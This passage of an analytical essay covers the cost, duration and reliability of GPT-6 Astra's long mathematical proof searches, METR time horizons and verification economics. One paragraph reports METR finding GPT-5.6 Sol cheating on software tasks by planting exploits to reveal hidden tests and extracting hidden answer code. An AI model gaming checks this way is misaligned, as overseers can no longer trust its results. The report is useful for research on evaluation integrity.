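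Adamczewski and Bloom's experiments allow an estimate that doesn't need an assumed speed. Ten of Astra's successful runs lasted from 5 to 84 hours each. Together they took 252 hours of working time and cost $3,955, or about $16 an hour at Astra's own prices. OpenAI's average of $200 per problem comes to about $360 to $400 at those prices. If OpenAI's searches cost the same per hour, they took 23 to 25 hours each on average.

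If output made up between a quarter and a half of the bill at Astra's prices, as it probably did in those experiments, that rate implies roughly 20 to 45 output tokens a second. This is well below 100, partly because an agent has to wait while Lean and other software run. OpenAI's searches for proofs in ordinary prose would have involved less waiting, so they may have been faster.

| Basis of the estimate | Per problem | All ten, one after another |
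|---|---|---|
| 1.9 to 3.7 million output tokens at 100 a second | 5 to 10 hours | 2 to 4 days |
| 6.7 million output tokens at 100 a second | 19 hours | 8 days |
| 10 million output tokens at 100 a second | 28 hours | 12 days |
| $360 to $400 at $16 an hour | 23 to 25 hours | about 10 days |

The first row accounts for spending on input, assuming the same mix of input and output as in Adamczewski and Bloom's tests. The third row's figure is too high because it uses Sol's later promotional price.

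Ten searches run one after another would take about a week on some of these assumptions. This is only weak evidence that noze's figure refers to search time, because a company with large data centres has no reason to wait for one search to finish before starting the next. A week of continuous work on *each* problem is unlikely, since 6.7 million tokens over seven days is only 11 tokens a second.

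Parallel agents could have made the searches much shorter. If 64 agents each wrote 100 tokens a second continuously, they would produce 6.7 million tokens in about 17 minutes. Real agents can't divide the work this evenly, because some steps depend on the results of others. One of the August searches could plausibly have taken anywhere from under an hour to more than a day. Alpöge's experiment with Claude Fable fits this range, since he had five of the ten proofs within 24 hours.

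### The cycle double cover prompt

OpenAI's best-documented search of this kind took place in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the 1970s. It says that if no single link holds two parts of a network together, the network has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. The run took just under an hour with 64 agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

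OpenAI released the full instructions as *Prompt used for “A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*. They begin with exact definitions and a list of results that would not count, such as a proof for special networks only. They allow up to 64 agents at once, compared with Sol Ultra's default of four, and put a "root" agent in charge of the others.

The root agent had to start with very different approaches and keep most agents from knowing which one was the current favourite, so that they would not all pursue the same attractive but incomplete idea. It kept a register of approaches, grouped by the mathematical idea behind them. If too many agents converged on one idea, the root agent had to move some of them to other ideas. If an approach came to depend on a missing lemma about as hard as the conjecture, the root agent had to mark it as blocked and reopen it only if an agent proposed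 a new mechanism. Agents could share ideas across approaches only after developing the approaches separately for a while.

Other agents looked for mistakes. OpenAI gave them a checklist of likely errors for this problem, such as counting a route that repeats a link as a loop, or assuming a statement equivalent to the conjecture. Every agent had to return something concrete, such as a lemma, an equation or a counterexample, rather than a progress report or "vague optimism".

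Much of the rest of the prompt is meant to stop the model from giving up. OpenAI told it to assume that a complete proof exists, not to answer that the problem is open, and to work for at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up". Sutherland called most of the prompt "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort". Scientific American reported that mathematicians often find that models avoid hard problems by pointing to earlier failures.

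Thomas Bloom thought persistence mattered for this proof in particular. He said that a natural way to label the network fails, and that a person might then shrug and conclude that the problem can't be so easy. A small, counterintuitive variation works, and the model kept trying variations until it found one that did.

If the conjecture had been false, these instructions would have required the model to find a proof that did not exist, which could have led it to produce a wrong argument that looked right. The error-checking agents are therefore especially important. The prompt is also inconsistent about what the root agent should do if it fails to find a proof. One passage lets it report its strongest partial result and the remaining gap, but a later one forbids partial results.

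The model was to work for at least eight hours before giving up, and it stopped early because it had a proof. In an hour, 64 agents can do up to 64 agent-hours of work. If every agent had written 100 tokens a second throughout, the run would have produced about 23 million output tokens, which would have cost about $690 at Sol's price in July. The true number was probably lower, since agents spend time waiting for tools and for one another.

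OpenAI may have run Astra in a similar way in August. Before the announcement, the company had stressed Astra's ability to coordinate multiple agents over long periods, according to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information. But OpenAI has not said how many agents worked on the ten problems or whether it set a minimum time.

### When the context window is full

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window has to hold the prompt, the model's earlier work and the results from its tools. OpenAI tested how well Astra could find particular passages in inputs of up to a million tokens. On the longest inputs, Astra scored 96.3% and Sol scored 73.8%. One agent could not keep everything from a search that produced several million tokens, even with a million-token window.

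The usual solution is compaction. When the window is nearly full, the model summarizes its work so far, and the harness replaces the history with the summary. The model then continues with most of its window free. In a long run this happens repeatedly, so later summaries condense earlier ones.

Compaction can lose details that matter. OpenAI gives the example of a programming session in which the summary leaves out why an attempted fix failed. In mathematics, an agent might show that a lemma fails for networks with a certain kind of loop, but the summary might record only that the lemma "did not work". The agent may later spend hours rediscovering the reason, or miss that the lemma holds for every other network, which would have been enough for the proof. It would be worse if the summary listed a lemma as proved when the agent had only checked examples.

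With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced another method in Codex that lets the model keep notes from one context window to the next, so it doesn't have to compress everything into a single summary each time. Astra can also search its earlier windows for a message or test result missing from the notes. The feature was experimental when OpenAI released Astra in September, and users had to switch it on.

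How a harness preserves earlier work can greatly affect a model's results. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard harness. Willison noted that it scored 99.9% for $19,000 with a harness that kept the model's reasoning between requests and used compaction. The second harness made both changes at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from compaction.

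It is not known whether the August runs used compaction or searchable notes. noze found that the Lean repository lists Codex as its framework, so some form of compaction is plausible, at least for the formalization. The searches may have needed neither. If 64 agents had shared 6.7 million tokens equally, each would have written about 105,000, which fits easily into a single context window.

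## Reliability on long tasks

A search that runs for a day gives a model thousands of chances to make a mistake, and one false step can invalidate a proof. Before Astra's release, The Decoder wrote that a key question was whether the model could avoid compounding errors and notice when its work had drifted off course as its context grew. The August proofs run to 249 pages, and reviewers have not confirmed an error in any main result. How much credit the model deserves for that depends on how errors build up and what catches them.

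### How errors build up

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of what happened before it, and one failure ruins the task. The probability of finishing correctly is then $p^n$. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right has about a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-step task correctly ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). For a 5,000-step task, the chance is below 1%.

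Now suppose the model catches and repairs 99% of its mistakes. A fatal error then happens once in 100,000 steps instead of once in 1,000, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises to about 99%:

$$(1 - 0.001 \times 0.01)^{1000} \approx 0.99.$$

The model is as careless as before, making about one mistake per task, but it nearly always recovers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often had the skill for each step but struggled to string many steps together. The conference paper on the same work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the models' progress mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use.

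The formula also shows how quickly the manageable task length shrinks as the required reliability rises. If errors occur at a constant rate, the task length a model completes 80% of the time is about a third of the length it completes half the time. For 99% reliability, it is one sixty-ninth. A model that completed 40-hour tasks half the time would complete 13-hour tasks 80% of the time and 35-minute tasks 99% of the time.

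### Where the independence assumption fails

The formula treats a task as a chain of steps, but much of a proof search is trial and error. A wrong idea wastes tokens but does no other harm if the model abandons it. Only the final argument has to be right at every step. A chapter of the August manuscript is about 25 pages, or perhaps 25,000 tokens, which is around 1% of the few million tokens that an average search probably used.

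Problems also differ in difficulty, which makes an average error rate misleading. Suppose a model never errs on half its problems and errs once in 500 steps on the other half, for an average of one error in 1,000 steps. If each problem takes 1,000 steps, the model completes all of the easy ones and about 14% of the hard ones, or 57% overall. It would complete only 37% if it erred once in 1,000 steps on every problem.

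Mistakes can also share a cause. A model that misreads a definition at the start will carry the error through the rest of its work, and it may misread it again when checking. A 99% repair rate for algebra slips is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would fix errors of this kind. Adding agents does not always help. The Decoder notes that groups of agents can do worse than a single agent on tightly linked work such as planning, because coordination takes effort and errors still compound.

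Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between runs only on the remaining third, so a retry could help only on those tasks.

OpenAI's published figures for Astra and Sol allow a direct test of whether repeated attempts at a task succeed or fail independently. On SRE-Bench, a set of tasks in which a model works out the logic of a program without its source code, Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% in four, whereas four independent attempts would have solved 96%. When Sol failed a task once, it usually failed all four attempts. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, which is close to the ceiling but still left one task in 125 unsolved,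 compared with about one in 5,000 if its attempts had been independent. On the Erdős problems, Astra similarly succeeded on every attempt at two conjectures and failed every attempt at most of the others.

### What a final check changes

If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with chance $q$, and attempts are independent, a lab needs $1/q$ attempts on average to get one success. The expected cost of a verified success is therefore

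$$\frac{c}{q}.$$

If each attempt costs $200, whether it succeeds or fails, and 10% of attempts succeed, the earlier formula gives an average cost of $2,000 per solved problem. With a reliable way to check the results, a model that fails nine times in ten is still usable, but each solved problem costs ten times what it would if every attempt succeeded.

Without a way to check the proofs, nobody knows which attempt to keep. Ten attempts at a 10% success rate produce one correct proof on average, but an attempt picked at random still has only a 10% chance of being correct, and running a hundred attempts would not change that.

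A weak check may not be enough. If it accepts every correct answer and also a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)f}.$$

With a success rate of 3% and a check that accepts 5% of wrong answers, only 38% of the accepted answers are right. If the success rate were lower, the check would have to be stricter to keep that percentage the same.

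If each check costs $v$, the expected cost becomes $(c+v)/q$, and $v$ can easily exceed $c$ when people do the checking. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, in which the organizers ran four AI systems on ten research problems. Thirty expert referees read the 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, but every new system would require that much refereeing again.

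A check must also work when a model tries to get around it. In June, METR (2026) began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than from any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Adamczewski and Bloom guarded against this by running their proof checker in a separate container that the agent could not access.

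### Checking at the end or along the way

In the August work, Lean came after the search, so it could filter finished arguments but did not guide the search step by step.

The difference can be very large on a long task. The table below assumes one error per 1,000 steps, as before, and a check that uses no compute and is always right. In the third column, the model checks its work only at the end and starts the whole task again if anything is wrong. In the fourth, it checks every 100 steps and repeats only the block that failed.

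| Steps in the task | Chance of no error | Expected steps, one check at the end | Expected steps, a check every 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 2,720 | 1,105 |
| 2,000 | 14% | 14,800 | 2,210 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 744,000 | 5,530 |

Checking only at the end is practical for a short argument but not for a very long one, where the model must also correct its errors along the way. Astra must have done this often in August, because the searches would otherwise have cost more than they did. OpenAI has not described how these errors were caught, but Astra may have run calculations or had one agent check another's lemmas.

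Adamczewski and Bloom's agent could use Lean from the start of each attempt and keep trying until it found a proof or reached a limit. This setup is closer to the last column, but it required the model to write every checked step in code.

OpenAI has not said how many finished arguments failed at the Lean stage, and the certificates for the ten that passed don't show it. If Astra formalized only those ten, its initial judgments of its own arguments were excellent. If it formalized forty, Lean rejected the other thirty, and Astra was much less reliable than the published proofs make it seem.

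### METR's time horizon

The usual measure of how well AI handles long tasks is METR's time horizon. For a given AI, let $p(t)$ be the chance that it succeeds at a task that takes a skilled person time $t$. The chance falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon at success rate $q$ as

$$\mathrm{th}_q = p^{-1}(q),$$

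the human time at which the AI's chance of success has dropped to $q$. The 50% horizon is the length of task that the AI completes half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, because it demands more reliability. GPT-4's 50% horizon was about four minutes.

METR's suite consists of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier, each with a program that scores the result. Several professionals usually attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's value instead. The AI then makes six separate runs at each task, and METR fits the curve

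$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t,$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the AI's general ability and $\beta$ how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. The horizons are the points where the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work on its own. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so an employee who already knows the code might need much less than eight hours for a task at an eight-hour horizon.

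For many uses, a 50% success rate is far too low. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the two it publishes, but the 99% horizon could still be much shorter.

The standard fit assumes that runs are independent once task length is accounted for. Nguyen and Fithian call this assumption "certainly wrong", though they add that the curves may still be right. When they reanalyzed 26 AIs, they found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

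### The estimate for Astra

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that the suite had few very long tasks and that estimates of how long those would take humans were often guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

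METR published a new suite on 20 November, with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

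The work week is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, and is a rough estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 40-hour week anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

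METR found that its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs in which the model cheated.

### Why one solved problem does not give a time horizon

Estimating a model's time horizon requires its success rate across many tasks, each with a known human completion time. A newly solved conjecture provides only one success and no human time, since no person had ever finished the task. So the 46 years that Connes's conjecture stood don't show that the model that disproved it has a horizon of decades.

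The ten August problems together don't give a usable time horizon either, because OpenAI chose them after Astra had solved them. If every task in a sample is a success, the fitted curve never falls to 50%, so the horizon is infinite. FrontierMath Erdős includes the failures, and Astra's success rate on it was 3%, but it gives no horizon because nobody knows how long a person would need for any of those conjectures.

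METR counts a task as long only if nobody can split it into independent pieces. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching a ten-million-word text for one sentence isn't a long task either, because many people could share the work. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

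A proof search can resemble either kind. When 64 agents try different ideas on a conjecture and one works, the task was partly a haystack that the agents divided among themselves. The human time is then ambiguous, because it could mean the years someone would take to find the idea or the weeks an expert would take to carry it out once it was suggested.

### How far the mathematics carries over

Astra's benchmark scores are much lower in some other areas than in mathematics. OpenAI's release page lists a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a similar split in Epoch AI's combined index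 of many benchmarks. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

OpenAI also reported uneven gains over Sol in the sciences. On Terminal-Bench Science, Astra scored 64.6% and Sol 22.4%. On GeneBench Pro, which OpenAI lists under science and health, Astra scored 37.1%, less than five points above Sol.

Epoch AI tested models on more everyday tasks, taken from its own office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The six included Astra's successor and Fable 5.2, the top two models on Epoch AI's index.

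### What happens inside OpenAI

OpenAI measured its own agents in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). The agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If agents also complete half of METR's tasks of about 40 hours, the same level of reliability holds for METR tasks more than ten times as long as OpenAI's.

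The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved checking on a training run, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

The gap looks wider still at 80% reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated METR's 80% horizon from Epoch AI's index and got 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's own 80% figure for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. METR never measured the 26.7 hours, and the ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models on both measures. OpenAI's 12-minute figure does not depend on the extrapolation.

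Accumulated errors alone can't easily explain that figure. At a constant error rate, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks that take about 50 minutes. OpenAI's agents reached 80% only on tasks of around 12 minutes. Many short tasks must therefore fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing background or an unclear request. Some may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam takes up. METR's suite contains fewer impossible tasks, since people completed most of its tasks.

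Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report in the same series, defined the term as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is consistent with the 46% figure because the definition doesn't specify a success rate. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

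### Agents as researchers

In its November update, METR also covered research work that depends on judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the same article describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" a year before, which seems slightly inconsistent with the finding that no design was useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

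### Is checkable work a special case?

Mathematics may make AI look more capable than it is in general. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind much of the recent progress, rewards a model for correct answers, and a computer can give those rewards millions of times only if it can tell which answers are correct. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that harder-to-check work may not have seen the same speed-up. Being able to check answers helps both to improve the model during training and to pick out its good attempts afterwards. People who have neither advantage are unlikely to get results like those of August.

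Zvi Mowshowitz argued the opposite in a post on the August results. Mowshowitz wrote that much of AI research can be checked: "If you speed something up, you know you sped it up." Researchers have plenty of other measures to improve, and many of these are at least as easy to verify as code and computer security, where models are also very strong.

A small experiment supports this for at least one kind of task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so changing the model alone made the work 1.8 times as fast. Participants could time the script to see whether a change had helped. The experiment was a pilot with a single task,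 and people directed the models throughout.

Mowshowitz is right that checkable work extends well beyond mathematics, but being able to check attempts isn't enough. In Adamczewski and Bloom's main run, Lean could check every attempt, and four of the five models still solved nothing. In the retry formula, their $q$ was too low. Parts of AI research also have a high $c$, because testing an idea can mean training a model. The August problems were more favorable on both counts. Astra could try an idea by generating some tokens, and recent papers already contained most of the ingredients for at least some of the problems.

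Research tasks therefore vary in how closely they resemble the August proofs. Making a script faster is very similar, since each test takes minutes. Developing a new training method is less similar, and choosing a question worth asking has no quick test. Even where a test exists, somebody has to run it honestly. Lean rejects a false proof however confidently the model presents it, but a lab has to repeat an experiment to discover that the report of it was overstated, and the price of every attempt should include the cost of that checking.
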